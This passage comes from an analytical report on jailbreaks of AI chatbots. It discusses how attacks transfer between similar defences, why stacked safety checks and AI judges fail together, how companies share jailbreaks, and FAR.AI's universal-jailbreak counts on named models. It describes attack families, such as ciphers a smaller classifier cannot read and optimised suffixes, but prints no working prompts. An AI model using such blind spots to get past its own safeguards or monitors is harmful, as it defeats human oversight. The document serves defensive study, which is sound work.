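| Reading question and answer together, Cunningham and colleagues | Part of the weakness, in one subject | Fewer serious jailbreaks, from small counts |
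| Qwen3Guard-8B, Young | Uncertain | Two thirds of new prompts misclassified, though these were also harder |

The two fixes that address part of the underlying weakness did not rely on a handful of observed attacks. Sharma and colleagues started from the content they wanted to block, and Cunningham and colleagues worked out why two different techniques had both succeeded. The second fix still depended on collected attacks, because they revealed that reading the question and the answer separately was a mistake. The researchers used the attacks to diagnose the design, which takes more thought than adding them to the training data.

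Checking every answer for the murderer's name would not fully protect the publisher either, because a reader could ask for the name in code, and the filter would have to recognise it there too. A classifier has to understand anything that the main model can understand, but it is usually a much smaller and cheaper model. AISI warns that a more capable system could therefore become easier to attack, if it can converse in a language or code that its classifier can't read. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks, so part of the solution may be to use a larger classifier each time the model improves.

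## Do shared defences create shared weaknesses?

Companies that learn from the same attacks may end up with similar defences. In tests on image classifiers, similar defences often failed against the same attack, even though each resisted ordinary attacks. Whether this helps an attacker depends on whether they need to beat any one of several systems or get past several checks in a row.

### Image defences that fail together

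Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied defences that aim to keep an image classifier accurate when somebody alters its input. These include adversarial training and purification, which leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification. A purifier may blur or compress the image, or add noise and then use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise along with whatever the attacker added.

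A company can keep its purifier secret, but the technique behind it is usually public. Wang and colleagues studied whether an attacker could practise on a public defence and then beat a private one that works in a similar way.

Common tests of transfer can overstate this risk. They let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels and count any wrong label as a success. Changes that large can degrade the image enough that several classifiers may mislabel it without sharing a specific weakness. Under those rules, the best published attack, built on an ordinary classifier, fooled three other ordinary classifiers 71.9% of the time. With a limit of 4 levels, it fooled them only 14.3% of the time. A smaller limit weakens any attack, but this one still fooled the classifier it was built on 96.4% of the time, so it mainly lost its ability to fool the others.

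Wang and colleagues therefore used the limit of 4 levels. They gave the attacker full access to one source system and no access to the target, not even to send it a test image. They counted only images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack.

Their attack was a standard many-step method with small additions to handle the randomness in purifiers. They kept it simple so that any success would come from shared weaknesses rather than clever design. When they built the attack on one diffusion purifier, its transfer success rate, counting each image as an attempt, averaged 80.4% across the eight other purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. Across the eight purifiers alone, it averaged 79.5%, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%.

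The table compares this with the results for adversarially trained classifiers and for vision-language models whose image-reading component had gone through adversarial training.

| Target | Attack built on an undefended system | Attack built on a similar defence | Attack built on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier behind a purifier | 16% | 79.5% | Not measured for most |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 0.4% (one pair) | 5.8% | 14–42% |
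| Vision-language model with a defended image component | 0–0.6% | 6–12% | 13–14% |

In every row, the attacker did much better by practising on a similar defence than on an undefended system. The adversarially trained classifiers held up best, as an attack on one fooled another only 5.8% of the time. That is still about a fifth of the average success rate of direct attacks on them. Attacks on an ordinary classifier always fooled that classifier, but fooled other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time. Adversarial training therefore left the classifiers with far fewer weaknesses, but they shared a larger proportion of those that remained.

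To find out why, Wang and colleagues mapped which pixels each system still responded to after small changes. The maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, while those of the defended systems overlapped. They argue that robust systems learn to ignore small changes in most of the picture and keep responding to the parts that show the object, which are much the same for all of them. This is another case where similarity between models helps attacks transfer.

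The evidence for purifiers is harder to interpret because the source and target systems had the same classifier behind the purifier. The attack also fooled that classifier 87.6% of the time without a purifier, so the purifiers may have failed to protect against an existing weakness rather than created a shared one. But the shared classifier can't be the whole explanation, because attacks built on a simple blurring filter with the same classifier behind it succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers.

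All these experiments used images, and each tested transfer only within one family of defence. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an attack on a purifier would also work on an adversarially trained classifier. They also left out defences that reject suspicious inputs, which they expect to behave differently. The safety classifiers around chatbots are defences of this kind, so the 80.4% figure is weak evidence about them.

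For images, the results undermine the popular precaution of switching at random between several defences so that an attacker never knows which one is running. Switching gives little protection if one attack beats most of the defences.

### Five systems and one attack

Suppose five companies each run one system, and a given attack has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of beating any one of them. If the systems fail independently, the chance that the attack beats at least one is

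$$1-0.98^5\approx 9.6\%.$$

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of breaking each of five AI systems. If their defences fail independently, the chance that at least one system breaks is about 10%. If all five use the same defence, that chance falls to 2%, but they all break at once. The average number of broken systems is 0.1 in both cases.

Now suppose that one company puts five checks in a row, and the attack must get past all of them. If the checks fail independently, the chance is

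$$0.02^5=3.2\times10^{-9},$$

or about 3 in a billion. If the five checks are identical, an attack that gets past one gets past them all, and the chance is still 2%. The company has paid for five checks and received the protection of one.

A common defence can therefore help against an attacker who can try several systems and needs to break only one, while diverse defences help most when an attack must get past all of them. The first benefit shrinks more as the attacker makes more attempts. If the attacker has 50 different attacks, each with an independent 2% chance of beating any one defence, at least one will work on a shared defence 64% of the time, and on at least one of five separate defences 99% of the time. The same 50 attacks would still have only about a 1 in 6 million chance of getting past five independent checks in a row.

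The danger of shared weaknesses also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants a chatbot to give dangerous instructions needs only one of the five systems to fail, so against that attacker a 2% chance of failure is better than 9.6%. A prompt injection that makes agents steal from their users reaches more victims with each system it breaks. If all five fail together, users have no safe alternative to switch to.

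All of this assumes that the shared defence is exactly as strong as the separate ones. It could be stronger if companies pool their best work, or weaker if they all adopt the cheapest option.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Real systems fall somewhere between independent and identical. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that see the same input. If the checks miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

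$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0, this is the product of the two miss rates. The table applies the formula to two defences that each miss 2% of attacks.

| Correlation between misses | Attack beats at least one of two systems | Attack gets past two checks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 3.76% | 0.24% |
| 0.4 | 3.18% | 0.82% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |

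A correlation of only 0.1 between failures lets six times as many attacks past the stacked checks, but barely changes the odds for an attacker who can try several systems and needs to break only one. A moderate correlation therefore removes most of the benefit of stacking, while giving only a small part of the protection that a shared defence provides against that attacker.

The broadest evidence on how correlated language models' errors are comes from ordinary questions rather than attacks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

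On the first leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

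*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for the models' accuracy. As models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. It also finds that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which is a problem for any safeguard in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect when they used one model's answers to mark the others, since that model counted a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

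Correlated mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right.

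In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes a recent test on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

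Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, an applicant would have had a $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable for the job, so not all of the agreement is error. But if safeguards followed the same pattern, some attacks would get past nearly every system, however many companies there were.

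None of these studies measured how models respond to attacks. Models that choose the same wrong answer in an exam do not necessarily miss the same jailbreaks. To find out how often safeguards fail together, researchers have to test them against the same attacks.

### Safety checks on the same request

Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) connects this to the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Defence in depth is standard in nuclear safety, and AI companies now cite it too, but it works well only if the protections have different weaknesses.

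Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the checks that decide if an AI agent may take an action, such as deleting a database, share weaknesses. The test used 560 actions that a system ought to block, four AI judges, and a filter made of 174 hand-written patterns. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The filter alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. Yet the filter and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

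Yang turns such figures into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

where $P$ is the share that every layer misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, $\ln 0.052/\ln 0.105$ is about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of a layer. All four judges together were worth 1.65 layers, on a stricter count in which passing an action to a human reviewer is a miss.

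Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Three of the original four were Anthropic models and one was from OpenAI. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another's. The OpenAI and DeepSeek judges together were worth 1.26 layers. This fits the exam results, in which accurate models from different companies made similar mistakes.

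Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Yang expanded the original filter's set of patterns, and the new version missed 20% fewer dangerous actions. But when he combined it with any three of the judges, the stack missed exactly the same actions as with the original filter, because the judges already caught the additional actions that the new patterns caught.

The pattern filter is not a general solution. It missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a cloud-computing set that its rules did not cover. On risky code snippets collected by another team, the filter and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker in the study adapted to the defences, and anybody who knew the patterns could have written an action that none of them matched. Yang also says he detected no correlation between the filter and the judges, which does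 not show that they are independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks adapted to each safeguard. They put up to seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests in three separate runs. The safeguards included a safety classifier, two detectors that read the model's internal numbers, and a filter for improbable text. Without safeguards, the model complied 74% of the time. With only the safety classifier, it complied 3% of the time, and adding the other six brought no measurable improvement (2%).

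Without the safety classifier, the remaining six safeguards let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% expected from tests of each one alone. The best single safeguard of the six let through 65%. Four pairs of safeguards did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair alone.

The weaker safeguards did little because most of them almost never blocked the adapted attacks. The filter for improbable text stopped every prompt with an optimised suffix but none of the prompts written in fluent sentences, so combining it with another safeguard helps only against optimised suffixes. Even the safety classifier was weaker than the 3% figure suggests, because a different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

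With all the safeguards combined, the model refused 83% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8% when undefended and 26% with the safety classifier alone. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60% of the first set, so some of the combined refusals came from the safeguards interfering with one another. One safeguard rewrites the model's instructions and another has it vote over scrambled copies of the prompt, and the two together caused refusals even when neither did so alone.

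Some failures overlap whichever safeguards are chosen, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the undefended model, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62 for this reason alone. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. After adjusting for the difficulty of each request, 71% of the overlap between the safeguards other than the classifier disappeared. On Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34%. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap between his judges, depending on how he measured it.

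Correlated failures don't prove that two companies have copied each other's defences. Some attacks are hard for everybody to spot, so even defences built in isolation would tend to miss the same ones. Real stacks of five checks are unlikely to approach the figure of 3 in a billion, which assumes the checks fail independently.

### Several models judging together

A developer could instead have several models discuss a request and reach one verdict. Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested this with one, two or three agents reviewing a chatbot's answers. A single agent gave the verdict alone, while in larger groups a final agent judged the answer after the others had analysed it. Wit and Pang collected answers to 390 requests with each of three ready-made jailbreak templates, and treated a stronger model's verdicts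 as correct.

| Template's success with no defence | Unsafe answers passed by 1, 2 and 3 agents | Harmless answers blocked by 1, 2 and 3 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5, 29 and 31 of 116 | 200, 26 and 3 of 274 |
| 49% | 5, 36 and 41 of 190 | 27, 7 and 2 of 200 |
| 55% | 6, 82 and 139 of 215 | 110, 40 and 19 of 175 |

Adding agents made the system block far fewer harmless answers but let through many more unsafe ones. For the weakest template this was arguably a good trade, because the single agent had blocked most of the harmless answers. For the strongest template, three agents let through 65% of the unsafe answers, compared with 3% for one agent. In their summary, Wit and Pang describe the multi-agent systems as more resistant to jailbreaks, but by these counts they were less resistant.

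All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, so nothing in the setup gave them different weaknesses. The single agent passed six unsafe answers for the strongest template, and five of those also got past the two larger groups. Wit and Pang suggest that splitting up the task may also make the agents miss the context of the whole exchange. A group of current models would surely judge better than GPT-3.5, but Yang's much newer judges still had many of their misses in common.

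The kinds of defences a developer combines seem to matter more than the number. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 28 defences and combinations of defences on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* Some defences, such as reminding the model to be safe, made it more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. Others, such as rephrasing the request before the model answers, made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Combining two reminders made the model safer but less helpful. Combining a reminder with rephrasing made it refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

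The improvement started from a low base. On one benchmark, the larger LLaVA-1.5 model refused 10% of harmful requests with no defence and 25% with the best single defence. Such results can show which defences complement each other, but not that the combination would withstand a determined attacker.

### A small model as an early warning

Transfer can also help the defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes a way to predict whether a prompt will jailbreak a large model by trying it on a tiny one first. The tiny model writes 20 draft answers, which users never see. A safety classifier reads each draft together with the prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if the classifier flags more than 15% of the drafts.

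The researchers tested this with jailbreaks built against three large open models, including Llama 3 70B. Compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, the drafts reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average. The reduction was 57% for attacks using optimised suffixes, but only about 8% for attacks using automated mutation of prompts. Compared with a classifier that read the large model's real answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, but the results varied so much between attacks and models that using the real answer must sometimes have worked better.

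The clearer advantage is speed. The drafts took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's answer took more than 334 seconds in the worst case. The system also handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same share as the classifier alone. However, those prompts were ordinary tasks and did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

This defence can work even if an attack doesn't transfer reliably to the tiny model. Harmless prompts almost never led the tiny models to write anything unsafe, so the system can block a prompt when as few as 4 of its 20 drafts are unsafe. If a jailbreak makes the tiny model write an unsafe draft 30% of the time, and the drafts are independent, the system would block it about 89% of the time. If the jailbreak works on only 10% of drafts, the system would block it about 13% of the time.

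Stacked checks need to fail on different attacks, but the tiny model is useful because it fails on the same attacks as the large one. Small, poorly defended models work well for this because attacks usually transfer from more robust models to less robust ones. The tiny model can miss attacks that work only on the large model. In the main tests, the jailbreaks targeted the large models, and nobody revised them to get past the tiny one. The researchers argue that such attacks would be hard to make because the two models split text into different pieces. That may hold for optimised suffixes, but it is less convincing for a cipher that the large model can read and the tiny one can't.

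## What has sharing attacks between companies achieved?

Leading AI companies now share jailbreaks under a formal agreement, and they say it has made their systems safer. No public data measure the effect of sharing itself, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. In July 2026, testers using mostly public techniques found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the flagship models of two large companies. One of them, Google, had signed the agreement more than a year earlier.

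### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by AI companies, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Sharing began informally, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025). For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms. All the members have now signed a voluntary agreement that sets out what they can share and gives them some legal protection when they do.

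The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as a known attacker's methods, and dangerous capabilities that a company notices in its models. It applies only to severe risks, such as weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it would not cover a trick that gets a chatbot to write insults.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists what a company may do with the information it receives, solely for safety and security: improve its safeguards against known attacks, test its own models, and generate artificial training data to close known gaps. A company could therefore retrain a classifier on attacks that broke a rival's model. The restriction probably makes companies more willing to share, since a competitor can learn something about how a system works from a record of how somebody broke it.

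In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, safety protocols and repositories of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their safety work. The May document went a little further and claimed concrete improvements at member firms. The Forum did not publish how many attacks members exchanged, how many worked on the recipient's system, or how long the fixes took. Companies have reasons to keep such figures private, because they would embarrass the weaker firms and might help attackers. But the Forum is an industry body describing the success of its own programme, and outsiders can't tell whether the repositories contained anything new to the recipients.

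The Forum says that sharing depends heavily on trust, and that companies will hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. It also warns against burdening participants with information of little value. A pool made up mostly of attacks on weak models would burden the strongest companies in this way.

The companies outside the agreement include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot. Their absence is a serious gap, because developers of weakly defended systems have the most to learn from other companies' attacks. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this.

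### Who receives the contest attacks

Gray Swan shares the results of its public contests differently. After the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received all the attacks.

This rule hides a company's weaknesses from its rivals, which presumably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also withholds the most useful attacks from companies that could use them. OpenAI and Meta, for example, would not receive the attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which transferred best. Anthropic does receive the attacks on Alibaba's Qwen, but they are almost useless to it. A company whose own model broke many times already has plenty to fix, so the missing attacks matter most after it has fixed those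 weaknesses.

The two institutes have the full dataset, so they could warn companies when an attack found on another company's model also works on theirs, without handing over the rest of the data. Dziemian and colleagues do not describe any such arrangement. Gray Swan offers to run its full benchmark on request, which lets a developer find out how many of the stored attacks succeed against its model without Gray Swan publishing them. The score would show that there is a problem, but the developer would need more detail to fix it.

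### A suspended model and two rating scales

A report from another company, Amazon, led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The US government's export controls barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It also suspended Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

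Amazon and Anthropic belong to the Forum, so they already had a private channel for reporting flaws. But neither the companies nor the government had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic considered this one minor, but the controls stayed in place for 18 days.

Anthropic then began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scale is roughly exponential, so each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it.

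In November the Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses almost the same four factors. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for each factor, as Tom's Hardware describes them.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing tools and models can do | Gives about the abilities of the model without safeguards |
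| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by somebody with a lot of expertise | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anybody can look it up |

Capability gain matters most in both drafts. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that scores zero for it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Capability gain is measured against the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

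By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably have rated CJS-0, since other models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have spared everyone the 18 days. But Anthropic drafted its scale after the dispute and had an interest in one that rated the finding as minor. The low rating would also rest largely on Anthropic's own tests of other models. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a rating when they think the formula underestimates the risk, but not lower one.

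The Forum's draft is open for public comment until December 21, 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari's *Explained* (2026) reports that the Forum will test the draft against a range of jailbreaks. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so companies still have no common scale for a jailbreak that yields help with biological weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

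A company deciding whether to warn others would want to know how many systems the jailbreak can break, and neither draft has a factor for that. Breadth and scope count the tasks that the jailbreak works for on one system. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that started at Mozilla, does count the companies affected. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,V+0.15\,M+0.30\,R+0.30\,F),$$

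where $V$ is the share of companies affected, $M$ is the share of models affected, $R$ is the share of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and $F$ is the average quality of the harmful answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects, and has an average quality of 80%. It scores 6.95. If it affected only one company and two models, it would score 5.2.

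Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools could make a shared weakness look less serious. Suppose one attack breaks similar models from five companies. Each company could argue that the attack adds little, because an attacker could get the same help from the other four companies' models. All five might then rate the attack as minor, although it is worse for the public than one that breaks a single model. The companies could avoid this by agreeing to leave other jailbroken models out of the comparison.

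### Contracts that keep a jailbreak at one company

Independent researchers also find many jailbreaks, but their contracts may prevent them from warning every company affected. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe this problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026).

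OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it isn't clear whether a researcher who sells OpenAI a universal jailbreak, and then discovers that it also breaks Claude and Gemini, may tell Anthropic or Google.

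They cite the wording of the contracts, but no documented case in which a company suffered because nobody could warn it. OpenAI could also pass the jailbreak on to Anthropic and Google through the Forum. But the Forum's agreement is voluntary and would not help a company outside it, such as SpaceXAI.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme with looser terms for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. It requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They may also publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme covers only one model and one kind of harm, and it does not pay researchers.

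Elsewhere, researchers may have nowhere useful to send a report. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, because a written report could later help prove that a company knew about a danger.

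Google gives a different reason, saying that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing these flaws takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers users to report problems inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option let them describe a jailbreak method, and Google did not promise to act on a report. They also dispute that fixes take so long, since some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

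They are right about a reported technique and many of its close variants, but Google has a point that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. Reports are still worth accepting, because long-term work on a weakness also needs examples of how people exploit it, and a quick repair can protect users in the meantime.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their confidentiality terms, so that researchers can warn governments and other affected companies and can describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also propose an independent clearing house, which would work as follows:

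1. Researchers and users send it jailbreaks at any time of year, after it has checked who they are.
2. It rates each jailbreak on a published scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and everybody keeps the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the companies fix it.
4. It then helps the researcher to publish, pays a reward from a fund that the companies provide, and releases statistics on each model.

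Software security has worked in a similar way since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of flaws and organising repairs across several companies. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

This process suits jailbreaks less well than software bugs. A software patch usually removes the bug for users who install it, but a new classifier may block the reported jailbreak and miss a variant. Publishing the method after the deadline would then show attackers where to start looking. A deadline helps even less with an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly address this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential and allowing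 only general descriptions.

An independent body would still solve a problem that narrower contracts don't. Each company now grades the jailbreaks in its own system, often by unpublished criteria, and looks better if it grades them as minor. Gleave also has an interest, since FAR.AI tests models for companies and would gain influence from independent grading. That doesn't weaken the argument much, because the companies' conflict of interest is plain from how their programmes work.

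Companies may need a separate channel for sharing incidents that involve AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a proposal for companies to share reports of agents misbehaving, including near misses. Companies rarely publicise near misses, although these could warn other organisations that run similar agents.

### The risk of a leak

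Sharing an attack increases the number of people who could leak it. A clearing house would also hold attacks on every company's systems in one place, so a single break-in could expose every attack.

Leaking an attack would do little harm if the technique is already on public forums. Attacks that beat the best-defended systems would do the most damage if leaked, but weaker companies could also learn the most from them.

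Keeping an attack secret within one company also carries risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell one on the black market. Others may publish theirs out of frustration, or to force the company to fix the flaw quickly. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time, because someone else may find the same jailbreak independently.

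People who hold an attack can reduce the harm from a leak by sharing less detail, but this also gives recipients less material for training a classifier. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its July 2026 findings before publishing a redacted one, and governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request the full version. An organisation can also test another company's model for that company, as Gray Swan offers to do, or describe an attack method without supplying a working prompt.

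The risk of sharing an attack seems acceptable when every recipient can quickly fix the weakness it exploits, especially if the attack's parts are already public. The case for sharing is much weaker when an attack breaks nearly every system and also works on open-weight models, since no embargo would last long enough for everyone to be safe. It may then be wiser to warn other companies and offer to test their systems than to send them the attack.

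### Defences that have not spread

FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 are the best public evidence of how well companies have learned to defend against known attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, nearly all from published research, public code and online communities. They adapted the ideas instead of copying the prompts, because companies tend to block prompts that have circulated widely.

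The collection had 23 basic strategies for presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as personas, 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into an image, and 6 follow-up messages. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Timm and colleagues picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

Running all 1,500 attacks on every harmful request would have cost too much, so they were tested in stages. Each attack was first tried on 8 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it succeeded on at least half of the requests in an area, it was tried on 24 more in that area, and if it succeeded on half of those, it was tried on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72.

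| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that the attacks the expert chose succeeded far more often than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both methods did best in the same areas on the same models, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

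The automated judges that Timm and colleagues used missed about 24% of the real successes in a sample that people checked, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. An attack that really worked on 90% of the requests would therefore score about 69% on average, too low to count as universal, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably underestimates.

These results show that known defences have not spread. The attackers used mostly public techniques, and Timm and colleagues say that companies could stop these attacks with defences that others already use and have described publicly, such as filters and monitors. SpaceXAI could have learned about attacks like these without access to a confidential repository.

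Membership of the Forum does not explain the difference either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all members, but Google's model still had 249 universal jailbreaks, so membership does not guarantee good defences. Four models from four companies are too few to test whether it helps. The companies may differ mainly in how much they invest in defences. Timm and colleagues think that the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of repeated work on layered defences, which fits Google's claim that the problem takes a long time to fix. Google and SpaceXAI may also have been less willing to block harmless requests. All 360 requests in the test were harmful, so the results don't show how often the stronger safeguards block harmless ones.

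Grok improved unevenly between Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they included about as many or more on Grok 4.5, and random attacks found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. If SpaceXAI strengthened its biological safeguards between versions, the benefit did not extend to chemistry or explosives. Timm and colleagues did not establish what SpaceXAI had changed.

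The test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which can show that such attacks are rare, but not that none exist. If 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be at least 300,000 of them, and 1,000 random picks would still miss them all about 5% of the time.

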